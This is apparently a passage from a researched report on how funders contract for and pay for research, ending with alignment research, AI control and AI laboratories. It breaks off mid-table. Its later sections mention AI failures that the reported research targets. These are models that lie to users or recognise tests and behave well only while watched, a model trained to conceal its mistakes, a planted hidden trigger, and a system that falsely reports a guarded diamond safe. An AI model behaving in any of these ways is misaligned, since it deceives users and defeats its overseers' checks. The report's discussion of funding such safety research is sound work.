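In this example the buyer could reach the same threshold with a bonus of £1,333 and no share, or with a share of about 11 per cent and no bonus. Liu and colleagues find other cases in which only a combination gives the right incentives. Suppose an idea will probably work but might do harm, and the engineer knows how severe the harm would be. A test is worthwhile if the harm would be small, or so severe that the test would almost certainly catch it. For harms in between, it may not be. A contract therefore has to get two thresholds right. If the limit on losses protects the engineer at one threshold but not the other, a share of the value without a bonus can't get both right. If the limit is very low, no combination of the two can.

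A bonus alone discourages a laboratory from testing long shots. Suppose an idea has a 5 per cent chance of being worth £400,000. Testing it would gain £9,250 on average, but a £1,333 bonus would bring the laboratory only about £117 on average, so it wouldn't spend £400 on the test. It would run the test if offered a 5 per cent share and a £1,000 bonus. Liu and colleagues find that when the buyer knows very little about the range of ideas, the best contract combines a share and a bonus, provided the buyer mainly cares about tests that promise a substantial gain.

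These are theoretical results, and they assume that the engineer runs the experiment once and that the company eventually learns what the feature is worth. A software company may learn that within a year, but a foundation might wait ten years to find out whether an explanation of vaccine failure was useful, and even then couldn't price it reliably.

Buyers can also have the opposite problem, where researchers propose too few bold projects because a failure would damage their reputations. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2026), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, argue that in this case it is cheaper to pay researchers after a failure than after a success. Suppose a researcher's confidence in her projects is spread evenly between 20 and 80 per cent, and the foundation wants to hear about any with at least a 40 per cent chance of success. To propose a project with a 40 per cent chance,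 she would need an extra £6,000 on average to make up for the risk to her reputation. The foundation could provide this with either a £15,000 bonus for success or a £10,000 payment for failure. The projects she then proposes succeed 60 per cent of the time, so the success bonus costs an average of £9,000 per proposal and the failure payment £4,000. Most of the success bonus goes to promising projects she would have proposed anyway.

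The payment could be a guarantee of another year's funding instead of cash. But Lukyanov and colleagues assume that the researcher's effort isn't hidden, and a lazy or dishonest researcher would welcome a payment for failing. They also note that advisers who already know how able they are can instead propose too many risky projects.

### Fees that a judge decides

A buyer who can't define good work with a formula can base payment on its own judgment of the work. American agencies do this with award fees, usually paid on top of reimbursed costs. Suppose the foundation sets aside £80,000 in award fees for the vaccine study and reviews the laboratory's work twice a year. If it awards 75 per cent of the £40,000 available in the first half-year, the laboratory gets £30,000. In American defence contracts, a board of officials recommends a score and a more senior official decides. The contractor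 can appeal, but only to that senior official.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) found that these fees had little connection with results. GAO studied a sample of 93 large award-fee and incentive-fee contracts, and research and development accounted for about half the money. It estimated that the typical award-fee contractor received 90 per cent of the available fee, and that the department paid about $8 billion in total. Contractors received 70 per cent or less of the available fee in only 9 per cent of review periods. About half of the contracts also gave contractors another chance to earn fees they had missed.

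Four troubled development programmes had paid their main contractors $1.7 billion in award fees.

| Programme | Rise in research and development cost | Share of award fee paid |
|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | 99.5% | 74% |

These figures suggest that the fees gave contractors little reason to work harder. If excellent work earns 95 per cent of an £80,000 fee and mediocre work earns 85 per cent, excellent work earns only £8,000 more. The figures don't prove that the contractors worked badly, because a contractor can work hard on a hopeless plan, and GAO also blames the department for starting programmes with immature technology and unrealistic estimates.

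GAO cites research showing that many officials began with the full fee and looked for reasons to deduct from it. The criteria also often had little to do with the result. In one navy shipbuilding contract, half the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management matters such as how responsive the contractor was and whether its paperwork arrived on time. Contracting staff told GAO that award and incentive fees had improved performance on an estimated 77 per cent of contracts. By improved performance, however, they often meant that the contractor's managers were more attentive to them, and the department had collected no data to test their opinion.

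A stricter criterion can stop the buyer from paying for failure, even if it doesn't make the project succeed. The contractor on the Airborne Laser programme had received 95 per cent of the available fee while costs rose and the schedule slipped. In 2002 the department tied the fee to a successful demonstration by the end of 2004. The contractor missed that goal and received none of the $73.6 million available.

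After the report, the defence department told its officials to link fees to results, but GAO notes that the department's 2007 guidance still allowed up to half the fee for merely satisfactory work. The federal rules in force before the recent rewrite, *Subpart 16.4*, banned award fees for work that was below satisfactory overall and denied contractors a second chance at fees they had missed. High payments continued at the Energy Department. Executive Gov (2019) reported GAO's finding that the department had paid more than 90 per cent of performance incentives without good information on what its contractors' work had cost.

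The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Cost-Plus-Award-Fee Contracts* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. According to Executive Gov, officials generally oversaw contractors well and justified the fees, but they failed to justify them on three of the 27 contracts the auditors reviewed and broke administrative rules on 78 per cent. The audit doesn't settle whether the fees made contractors work harder, because a well-documented fee can still be a poor incentive.

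Defining the result in advance doesn't remove the need for judgement either. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) examined nine completed orders under contracts that were supposed to pay for reaching a defined state of clean-up. Three of the orders never defined one. In another three, the government and the contractor cut or postponed work after signing, so the contractor did less to reach a revised goal. *Outcome-Based Contracting in U.S. Government* (Finkenstadt and Cummins, 2026) describes a wider tendency for contracts to shift from serving their purpose to ensuring compliance, even when neither side wants this. It relies largely on the views of procurement officials and executives, but the clean-up contracts fit its description. The parties to a research contract could redefine progress on a vaccine study at least as easily.

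### Promises a buyer has reason to keep

An award fee works only if the contractor trusts the buyer. Suppose the foundation promises the laboratory £50,000 if it is pleased with the year's work. Both sides know the work is excellent, but the laboratory couldn't prove it in court. The foundation can save £50,000 by claiming to be disappointed. If the laboratory expects this, the promise won't make it work any harder.

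Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) explains when such promises are believable. Suppose working with this laboratory is worth £20,000 a year more to the foundation than using the next-best one, and each year the foundation has an 80 per cent chance of needing the laboratory again the next year. The future relationship is then worth £80,000, so the foundation would lose more by cheating than the £50,000 it would save. If the chance is only 50 per cent, the relationship is worth £20,000, and the laboratory should not believe a promise of a larger bonus.

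Levin shows that the total gain to both sides from the relationship limits how much judged pay the foundation can credibly promise. If the laboratory values the relationship more than the foundation does, for example, the two can agree a lower fixed payment, which gives the foundation more to lose if it breaks its word. The theory also explains why judged pay works better for a foundation that expects to fund vaccine research for decades than for one commissioning a single report.

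The promise is harder to keep when only the foundation knows what it thinks of the work, because the laboratory can't tell an honest complaint from an excuse to save money. The laboratory will believe a bad verdict only if the foundation also loses something by giving it. In Levin's model, the best contract has only two levels of pay, and the relationship ends after a bad verdict. The foundation then loses a useful laboratory, so it has no reason to pretend to be disappointed. But sometimes a laboratory that worked hard will be unlucky and lose its funding, which will leave both sides worse off.

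A foundation following Levin would therefore decide only whether to renew, rather than set a finely graded fee. Older studies that GAO reviewed also found that the prospect of future contracts could motivate defence firms more than extra profit. But government agencies are badly placed to use this incentive because they often have to reopen work to competition. Their officials also have little to gain by withholding a fee, since the money isn't theirs and they have to keep working with the contractor. This may partly explain why the defence department paid so much of the available fee.

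### What a prize asks of the judge

The foundation can make its judgement more believable by promising to pay one of the competitors however it judges their work. If two laboratories compete for £300,000 and the foundation must give the money to one of them, it saves nothing by understating the quality of their work. A court only has to check that the foundation paid. This is the main advantage of the contests that Curtis Taylor analysed in *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995). In his model, several firms do research that nobody else can observe, each submits its best result by a deadline, and the sponsor pays a fixed prize for the best one.

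The judge of such a contest has to rank the entries but not put a value on each, though even ranking can be difficult. If the judge picks the better of two entries 70 per cent of the time, producing the better one raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 30 to 70 per cent. A £300,000 prize then gives the laboratory only as much incentive to produce the better entry as a £120,000 prize would with a perfect judge. If two laboratories both report that no single cause explains the vaccine failures, the foundation may do little better than choosing at random. The laboratories may also spend their time on whatever impresses the judge, such as a well-written report, which brings back the problem of unmeasured work.

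With a prize for reaching a target, the judge has to decide whether an entry meets the standard, and the foundation pays nothing if none does. This kind of prize suits the new blood test because the foundation can check the test's accuracy.

### Who pays for the losing entries

Competitors spend their own money before they know whether they will win. Suppose each attempt at the blood test costs a laboratory £50,000 and has an even chance of working. If several work, each is equally likely to be the best. Laboratories will enter only if their winnings would, on average, cover their costs.

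| Laboratories competing | Chance of a working test | Smallest prize that attracts them all | Foundation's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| 2 | 75% | £133,000 | £100,000 |
| 3 | 88% | £171,000 | £150,000 |
| 5 | 97% | £258,000 | £250,000 |

Although the foundation pays only one winner, its average payment covers the cost of every attempt. The third laboratory raises the chance of success by 12.5 percentage points for £50,000, so it is worth attracting only if a working test is worth more than £400,000. For the fifth, the test must be worth more than £1.6m.

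These prizes make no allowance for risk. With two competitors, each laboratory loses its £50,000 about five times in eight. A laboratory as risk-averse as the contractor in the illustrative project would want about £10,000 more on average, and raising the prize to provide it would increase the risk further. A research group with £10,000 in the bank can't enter without a loan, and a lender would have as much trouble judging its research as the foundation does. Prizes therefore favour laboratories that already have money, which may not be the ones with the best ideas. The foundation could pay part of each entrant's costs in advance, but it would then have to make sure that the entrants did the work.

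Taylor found that the sponsor of a research contest does better to limit the number of entrants and charge them a fee. In a crowded contest, each firm has little chance of winning and does less research. With few rivals, firms expect to make a profit, and the fee recovers some of it for the sponsor. For a small research group, the fee would be one more cost to cover before the work begins.

In *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (2003), Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale find that the buyer should invite only two firms and let each name the prize it wants. Suppose one laboratory develops a blood test worth £900,000 to the foundation and asks for £300,000, while another develops one worth £700,000 and asks for £80,000. The foundation chooses the second because it gains £620,000 rather than £600,000. Competition on price stops a laboratory with the better result from asking for too much. If one firm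 is clearly stronger, Che and Gale would handicap it to keep the contest close.

Che and Gale's contest is harder to judge, because the foundation has to know both which test is better and that it is worth £200,000 more than the other. The foundation also has to pick the two best laboratories before seeing any results. In Che and Gale's main model, a firm gets a better result by spending more, and luck plays no part. When luck matters, as in the table above, the buyer may have good reason to want more than two attempts.

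### A contract as the prize

A buyer can also reward a good idea with the contract to carry it out. For example, the foundation could give the laboratory that invented the new blood test the contract to manufacture it. Che, Elisabetta Iossa and Patrick Rey compare this with a cash prize in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (2021). In their model, the buyer can't verify research effort and doesn't know what carrying out the project would cost each firm.

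Suppose the inventor could make the tests for £205,000 and a rival could make them for £200,000. Choosing the inventor wastes only £5,000, but the chance of winning the contract may be worth much more than that to the inventor. A small preference for the inventor is therefore a cheap way to encourage research, because it changes the decision only when the two costs are close. A strong preference is expensive because the buyer may reject a far cheaper manufacturer.

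Che, Iossa and Rey find that the buyer should favour an inventor whose idea is valuable and disadvantage one whose idea isn't. This increases the difference in reward between good and poor ideas, giving inventors more reason to look for good ones. The buyer should add a cash prize only when the idea is very valuable.

This works for the blood test but not for an explanation of why the vaccine fails, which may not lead to another contract. It also does little for a group that can't pay for the research upfront, because the profit from the contract arrives even later than a prize would.

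### Letting researchers choose the problem

A contest usually requires the buyer to say what it wants. The US Air Force tried leaving that choice to firms in its part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies fund research by small firms. In its conventional calls, the Air Force specified a particular technology. From 2018 it also ran open calls, in which firms could propose anything the Air Force might find useful.

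In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje and colleagues compared firms whose proposals scored just high enough to win with firms that just missed. Firms on either side of the cutoff should be similar, so later differences between them probably come from the award. Winning an open award made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, obtain patents and win defence contracts outside the small-business programme. Conventional awards had no measurable effect on any of these, but they made a firm more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

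The contrast suggests that tightly specified calls mainly supported firms that had learned to win such awards. But the open calls also attracted different firms, which were typically younger and had done less business with the military. Part of the difference may therefore come from who applied, and the Air Force might have seen a smaller effect if it had given more freedom to the firms that applied to the tightly specified calls.

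The study also measures success by what investors and other buyers did afterwards. That is sensible for a new sensor or drone, because people spending their own money have a reason to judge it carefully. A laboratory that discovered why the vaccine fails, however, might attract no venture capital. An open call might still help the foundation find hypotheses it hadn't considered, but its reviewers would have to compare proposals about genetics, nutrition and vaccine storage, which is harder than comparing several plans for the same blood test.

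## How alignment research is commissioned from outside researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some researchers work on training better-behaved systems, while others look for ways to catch or contain a system that misbehaves anyway. Like the foundation with its vaccine study, a funder of this research often can't tell whether a failed project was done carefully, and it may also be unable to say what success would look like. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds alignment research and has a board of outside advisers. One of them, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, writes in a statement on AISI's website that making the goals of alignment concrete will itself take a great deal of research.

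A result that the funder can verify may also stop being useful within a year. Suppose a laboratory reports that its method detects 95 per cent of an AI model's lies. The funder can confirm the figure by rerunning the experiment, but the next model may lie in a different way or recognise that it is being tested. *Request for Proposals* (2025), from the American funder Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, warns that most techniques for making early advanced systems safe depend on those systems being unable to outsmart people completely. If only four in ten methods that work on today's models also work on the next ones, a funder that pays £100,000 for each success today spends £250,000 for each method that lasts. It could instead pay £250,000 only for the methods that last, but then the researchers would have to wait for their money and bear the risk that their methods fail on later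 models.

Few people can judge alignment research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of 21 research areas favoured subjects its own evaluators knew. Some of the research is easy to check, however. A mathematician can check a proof, and a funder that has hidden a flaw in a model can tell whether a researcher has found it.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, charities and companies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. New partners brought total funding to £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. The average is about £450,000 per project, and grants normally range from £50,000 to £1m.

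Recipients are paid monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. AISI's *How to apply* (2025) allows one payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances. *The Alignment Project Grant Funding Agreement* gives the standard terms for projects funded directly by AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Other members of the coalition may use different terms. Under DSIT's agreement, a recipient has to do the work and pay for it before claiming the money back, up to a fixed maximum. The milestones therefore affect when the money arrives, while the amount depends on what the recipient spent.

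AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* sets funding at 100 per cent of eligible costs, including the salaries of people working directly on the project, computing, data, software licences, travel and small equipment. Recipients must deduct any resale value that equipment will still have at the end. This would remove most of the laboratory's gain in the earlier example, where it bought a £150,000 machine in order to keep it. Salaries need a full audit trail, and the department can audit the accounts for seven years after the grant ends, but timesheets remain hard to check.

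The guidance excludes training, long-term capital spending and contingency costs. It has no category for profit, so the fixed payment A is zero. If the money runs out, researchers can ask for more, but AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) warns that they may not get it. The contractor therefore pays none of the costs up to the maximum (s = 0) and all of the costs above it (s = 1), unless the funder agrees to raise the maximum.

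Suppose the illustrative project had a maximum grant of £1.0m, equal to its expected cost. If costs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of £300,000 and the laboratory always finished the work, it would lose about £120,000 on average, because it would bear every overrun and keep none of the savings. The laboratory would probably limit its losses by running fewer experiments once money ran short, and the funder might not notice that it had received less research.

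The recipient bears other risks too. If the department considers progress unsatisfactory, it can demand back money it has paid, though it must first give the recipient a chance to fix any problem the department thinks can be fixed. If a recipient has spent £400,000 and sees a 2 per cent chance of having to repay it all, its expected loss is £8,000, and it can't charge a premium to cover this. Either side can also end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. The department won't pay the cost of dismissing staff, so a university that has hired a researcher for a year may have to find her another project.

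The terms for changing the plan are just as one-sided. The department can change the funded work by giving reasonable notice, but the recipient needs a formal variation. The two sides can agree on a variation at their monthly reviews, and a sympathetic grant manager could make the arrangement quite flexible. But a researcher who finds a better question in the second month depends on having such a manager.

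### Who can afford to wait

Suppose a three-person group spends £25,000 a month. It pays January's bills and claims the money back in mid-February. If the department takes two weeks to approve the claim and then the full 30 days the agreement allows for payment, January's money arrives at the end of March, when the group has already spent £75,000. A university could easily cover this, but the group in the auditing example, with £10,000 in reserve, couldn't pay its first month's salaries.

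The group also needs the department's written consent to borrow in connection with the grant, and the rules make interest payments ineligible costs, at least on finance leases. If the group can't pay its debts on time, the department can treat that as a default. The funders also check applicants' finances and reject applicants that look financially unstable. An independent researcher can still apply, but AISI will usually pair her with an organisation that receives and manages the money.

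AISI's separate Challenge Fund originally paid only when a project finished, so a group running a six-month project at £25,000 a month would have had to cover £150,000 before being paid. After hearing from applicants, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears, which it said would help smaller organisations with cash flow. Paying three months in advance would help much more. At 5 per cent interest, lending a group £75,000 for a year would cost the government £3,750. The government would lose more to the occasional group that took the money and did little work.

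A for-profit company may sell a stake to venture capital investors instead of taking a grant. It then doesn't have to wait for reimbursement, but the investors' return depends on what customers buy. A company that invents a good test for dangerous behaviour may therefore end up improving the parts of the test that customers will pay for.

The project's future is uncertain. AISI promised another round in the summer of 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants. In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120m for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI also tests new AI models, so outside researchers may receive only part of that money.

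### How other funders pay

The Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on mathematical guarantees of safety. The *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 proposal guidelines* offer to cover 100 per cent of project costs and require a detailed costing before anyone signs an agreement. Two funders that promise to cover all costs can still pay quite different amounts, because they treat overheads differently.

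AISI lets recipients claim overheads at a flat 20 per cent of labour costs without further paperwork. ARIA's *Eligible expenditure* offers a flat rate of 25 per cent of labour costs plus 5 per cent of all other costs. Both funders also let an organisation calculate its own overheads and show its workings. *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), from the American charity Schmidt Sciences, limits indirect costs to 10 per cent of the whole award. The table applies these rules to two projects that each have direct costs of £400,000.

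| Direct costs | AISI, flat option | ARIA, flat option | Schmidt Sciences, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300,000 salaries, £100,000 computing | £60,000 | £80,000 | £44,000 |
| £100,000 salaries, £300,000 computing | £20,000 | £40,000 | £44,000 |

Replacing £100,000 of computing with £100,000 of salaries raises the overhead payment by £20,000 under either British option, but does not change it at Schmidt Sciences. The British options therefore give a laboratory a reason to hire an engineer to write efficient code instead of buying more computer time, even when the computer time would be the better purchase. The standard overhead rates that American universities received during the war had the same effect.

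Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was broader. The foundation expected to spend about $40m within five months, in grants of roughly $50,000 to $5m. Researchers could apply for funding for computing, a single project lasting up to two years, the start-up costs of an academic laboratory or general support for an organisation. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and the foundation aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal.

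General support makes sense when nobody can describe the result in advance. The organisation can drop a poor idea and spend the money on a better one without asking the funder. This depends on choosing people who will work hard without being held to a specific result, as it did for the researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar and required more checks for grants to start a new organisation, which has no record to judge.

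DARPA, the American military's research agency, has tried supplying alignment researchers with engineers. Under its AICRAFT programme, it planned to pick six researchers in 2026 and give each a team from a software company, AE Studio, for a two-week trial. Each researcher would receive $1,000 for about four hours' work, and the most promising trial could continue for three months. This suits researchers who have more ideas than time, and they need no savings to take part. But such a short trial favours ideas that show results quickly. AE Studio also assesses the proposals and recommends which trials to extend, so it has a financial reason to find them promising.

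The UK government sometimes buys from a single supplier without a competition. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) is the notice of a £720,000 contract with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, to deliver the 2025–26 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Mila had to find, hire and pay the specialists who would write it. The government had appointed Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, to chair the report. It argued that the writers had to be accountable to him and that only Mila could arrange this.

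The argument is plausible, because much of the report's value comes from readers trusting its chair. But accepting it left the government with no rival bid to compare with Mila's price. The notice gives the contract's value but no payment formula, so it's unclear who would pay for an overrun. The government could easily verify that a report had arrived, and Bengio's reputation gave him a strong reason to make it good. A foundation commissioning a study from a little-known laboratory can't rely on the same incentive.

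### Prizes for alignment

A prize lets the funder pay after seeing the result. In the 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work well when the funder knows what it wants but not who can produce it, and when a solution is easy to verify. He thinks they may suit people who have recently become rich from AI. If their investments are growing quickly, they may do better to stay invested and pay a prize later than to give grants now. AI systems may also be able to help judge the entries by then, so today's few experts wouldn't have to assess applications.

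As one reader replied to Delaney, the investment argument works only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values a £2m prize next year no more than £1m today. Many researchers can't earn the same returns as a wealthy donor, but they are also likely to need a salary while they work.

The best-known alignment prizes show that much depends on what the judges have to decide. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American charity, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on how to get an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Suppose a system guards a diamond, and a thief replaces the diamond with a fake that looks perfect on camera. If people reward the system for answers that look right to them, it may learn to report that the diamond is safe. The center received 197 proposals and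 paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 smaller awards of $1,000. None solved the problem, but the center was willing to pay for ideas that got past the objections it had published.

The payments averaged about $1,400 per proposal. This is a cheap way to collect ideas from people with a spare week, but it wouldn't support anyone through a year of research. The judges also had to look for a flaw in each promising proposal, which took expertise that is scarce in this field.

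The Inverse Scaling Prize, which also began in 2022, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organisers offered up to $250,000, with a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each. They awarded 11 third prizes but no grand or second prizes, so they kept most of the money.

Some of the winning results did not hold when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the 11 tasks on larger models in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022). Performance still fell with size on only four tasks, and on six it fell at first and then recovered. The entrants had done nothing wrong, since their results were true of the models they tested, but a funder that wanted to know how future models would behave had learned less than it seemed.

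Answers to a more recent puzzle were easy to judge. Jane Street, a trading firm, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could work out the hidden trigger in an AI model. They had trained the model to behave differently when it received that trigger, so they could compare each answer with the right one. However, a method that finds a planted trigger may not find unwanted behavior that a model learned by accident.

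Delaney would use different kinds of prizes for different problems. He thinks prizes best suit hardware that verifies how people are using AI chips, because engineers can specify the device in detail. He considers AI control, which aims to keep even a misaligned system from doing harm, moderately suited to prizes. A sponsor could ask entrants to build a supervisor from a weak model to catch a stronger one misbehaving, and could set a minimum success rate and a limit on computing. But entrants might tune their supervisors to the particular misbehaviour in the test.

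He doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment itself well enough for a technical prize. A varied panel of researchers could award a very large prize once they agreed that the problem was solved, but he expects progress to come in many small steps, so he doesn't favour a single prize at the end. He also worries that prizes discourage researchers from sharing early results and failed attempts. He suggests smaller prizes for partial results, awarded only if the winners share them.

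Another of his readers proposed a way to deal with results that don't last. Ten juries would judge each of ten years of work, the first meeting one year afterwards and the last ten years afterwards. Each jury would award $10m to whoever had done most to make things go well in the year being judged, for a total cost of $1bn. A result that impressed people at first but failed on later models would win little from the later juries. Researchers would still need other income while they waited, and would have to guess what a jury ten years away would value.

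### Would more money buy better research?

Some alignment researchers fear that a large increase in government funding will attract people whose projects sound relevant but do nothing to solve the problem. Officials can't judge the work themselves, so they will consult the field's experts, and many of those experts will soon be people who work on such projects. Alignment research has no equivalent of the clinical trials that eventually show which cancer treatments fail, so weak work could keep winning grants for much longer.

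Suppose a small field produces 100 proposals, of which 20 are good. Reviewers approve 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the others, so they fund 32 projects, 16 of them good. If large sums then attract 800 proposals, of which 40 are good, the same reviewers approve 184, 32 of them good. A funder that can afford 60 projects and picks at random from those approved will get about ten good ones, fewer than before, despite spending nearly twice as much.

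These numbers are invented, and the result reverses if the money attracts enough good people. With 160 good proposals among the 800, the funder would get 30 good projects out of 60. Defenders of public funding argue that secure jobs attract able researchers, and that private funders also judge proposals by fairly superficial signs. They add that some alignment research, such as experiments on existing models, gives quick evidence of whether an idea works. Critics reply that money will then go to whatever is easy to test, while the most dangerous failures may be the ones no current test reveals.

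Funders address this worry mainly through how they choose projects. AISI judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. It assigns each shortlisted applicant an expert who helps improve the plan. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a separate panel makes the final assessment, so nobody scores a proposal they helped write. Open Philanthropy concentrated on areas its evaluators understood and left itself room to spend well above $40m if the applications were good enough.

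A funder that stays with subjects its evaluators know will misjudge fewer proposals, but may miss ideas from other fields. AISI deliberately included fields such as economics and cognitive science, where its own staff are less likely to spot a weak proposal. When a project ends, AISI checks the final report against the agreed outcomes. This can catch a laboratory that didn't deliver, but it can't show whether a method that meets those outcomes will work on the next generation of models.

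### Three commissions

Funders buy several kinds of alignment research. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* (2025) reports that the Alignment Project's priorities include benchmark design and computational complexity theory. Open Philanthropy's call covered several kinds of research on models' internals. No trial has compared forms of contract in alignment research, so the recommendations below are inferences from the theory and from evidence in other fields.

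| Commission | Uncertainty about cost | What the buyer can verify | Suitable payment | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test suite | Low | Most of the product | Fixed price, in pieces | The tests measure the wrong thing |
| A theorem | High | The proof, but not its relevance | Part of the costs, plus a prize | The assumptions don't fit real systems |
| A study of a model's internals | High, but a ceiling can limit it | Very little | Reimbursed costs, with a ceiling and reviews | The explanation fits only a few examples |

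Suppose a funder wants a test suite of 500 tasks that show whether an AI assistant hides its mistakes from users. After writing the first 50, a contractor should be able to predict the cost of the rest well enough that a fixed price would probably be cheaper than reimbursement. The funder could pay one fixed price for the first 50 tasks and agree on another for the remaining 450 once both sides have seen how the first ones turned out.

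The contract should specify how the funder will check the tasks. If the funder examines 50 of the 500 tasks at random, the chance of missing every faulty one is less than 1 in 200 when 50 are faulty, but about 1 in 3 when only ten are. The funder could therefore hold back part of the price until another laboratory has used the whole suite.

A suite of flawless tasks may still fail to detect concealment. The funder could pay a third party to train one model to hide its mistakes, and accept the suite only if it distinguishes that model from the original. The contractor shouldn't see either model beforehand, or it might write tasks that work only on them. Passing this check would show only that the suite catches one kind of concealment. A more capable model might recognise the tasks as a test and behave well until the test was over, and no acceptance check on today's models can rule that out.

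A funder might commission a theorem whose proof can be checked. Suppose it wants to know whether a person with limited time can reliably pick the right answer by watching two AI systems argue for different ones. Mathematicians can turn this question into a precise statement, but proving it might take two months or ten years. Each month of work is cheap because it requires little beyond salaries. The proof is also easy to check, particularly if the researchers write it in a form that a computer can verify step by step.

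This makes a prize attractive. If four groups would each spend £60,000 and have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 per cent. When several succeed, each is equally likely to be first. A prize of about £407,000 would be just enough to attract all four, and the funder would pay £240,000 on average. Delaney suggests combining prizes with advance payments. If the funder pays £40,000 of each group's costs, the prize can fall to about £136,000. The funder still pays £240,000 on average, but an unsuccessful group loses £20,000 instead of £60,000.

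A computer can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real AI systems. A group competing for the prize therefore has an incentive to choose the easiest version of the problem. For example, it might prove its result for a judge who never makes a mistake, and the funder would learn very little about human judges. To prevent this, the funder should agree on the exact statement with independent mathematicians before announcing the prize. It should also pay for a proof that the statement is false, because learning that a safety method can't work may be just as valuable, and a group that finds a counterexample would otherwise get nothing.

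Suppose a funder commissions a study of how a language model represents the difference between what it believes and what it tells users. Researchers can examine the numbers inside the model as it runs, but nobody knows in advance which method will help or whether the question has a clear answer. Delaney thinks the field could change direction within a year, and points to the decline of sparse autoencoders, a once-popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler parts. A contract that required sparse autoencoders would have committed the researchers to a method that later fell out of favor.

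The funder should reimburse costs up to a ceiling and review the work about every six months. With a budget of £50,000 a month, the funder risks about £300,000 between reviews. Unlike the department's standard agreement, the contract should let the researchers change their methods without permission, as long as they keep to the research question. A bonus for an important discovery would be a mistake, because the researchers would gain from exaggerating their findings and the funder couldn't easily tell.

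Researchers could mislead themselves even without a bonus. If they examine 200 parts of the model and each has a 1 per cent chance of appearing to track deception by luck, they have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one false lead. They can then write a persuasive paper using only the examples that fit. The funder can reduce this risk by paying a second laboratory to test the explanation on new examples and a different model, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Before the test, the first laboratory would have to predict how changing the part that supposedly tracks deception will alter the model's answers.

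## Buying alignment research from AI laboratories and from AI systems

A funder has good reasons to buy alignment research from a large AI laboratory, meaning a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that builds the most capable models. The laboratory has the models, the chips and many of the specialists. But it can also pay for its own alignment research and already does, so the funder has to ask how much of the research would have happened without its money. By contrast, a mathematics group that wins a grant to prove a theorem usually couldn't have afforded the work without it.

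### Work the laboratory would have done anyway

Suppose a government reimburses a laboratory for £10m of computing on safety research, and the laboratory would have spent £6m on such research without the contract. Even if every invoice is correct, the government has bought only £4m of extra research, at a cost of £2.50 for each extra pound. The other £6m replaced the laboratory's own money, which it can now spend on anything, including training a more capable model.

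Economists call the extra work the payment's additionality. An audit is unlikely to reveal it, just as an audit was unlikely to expose the relabelled blood tests in the vaccine study, but whether the government should sign depends on it. If the government values each pound's worth of safety research at £2, the £4m of extra work is worth £8m to it, which is less than the £10m it paid.

Only the laboratory knows that it would have spent £6m without the contract, so the government cannot be sure of paying only for the extra work. With the contract, the laboratory would spend £10m. If the government pays for all spending above £3m, it pays £7m for £4m of extra work. If it pays only for spending above £8m, it offers £2m towards that work, and the laboratory will refuse unless the work is worth the other £2m to it.

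If the baseline is the previous year's spending, a laboratory that expects the scheme can cut its safety spending by £1m this year and collect £1m more next year. Safety research would then fall before the scheme starts. The previous year's figure can also be badly out of date in an industry that grows this fast. If a laboratory with a £6m baseline doubles its computing and keeps the same proportion for safety, its safety spending will rise to £12m, and the scheme will pay it £6m for research it would have funded anyway.

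A government can often do better by choosing research that the laboratory has little reason to do unless it is paid. It could pay the laboratory to publish a method that would help its competitors, to repeat a rival's experiment, or to let outside researchers examine one of its models. The laboratory will want compensation for any advantage it gives away, so such work may cost more per hour of computing. But ordinary safety research is also expensive, because the government spends £2.50 for each extra pound of research it gets.

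### One pool of chips

AI laboratories can use the same chips for safety research, for answering customers' questions and for capability research, which makes models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement for its public share sale describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how Anthropic spent its computing budget in the first half of 2026, but notes that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

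| Use | Spending | Share of total |
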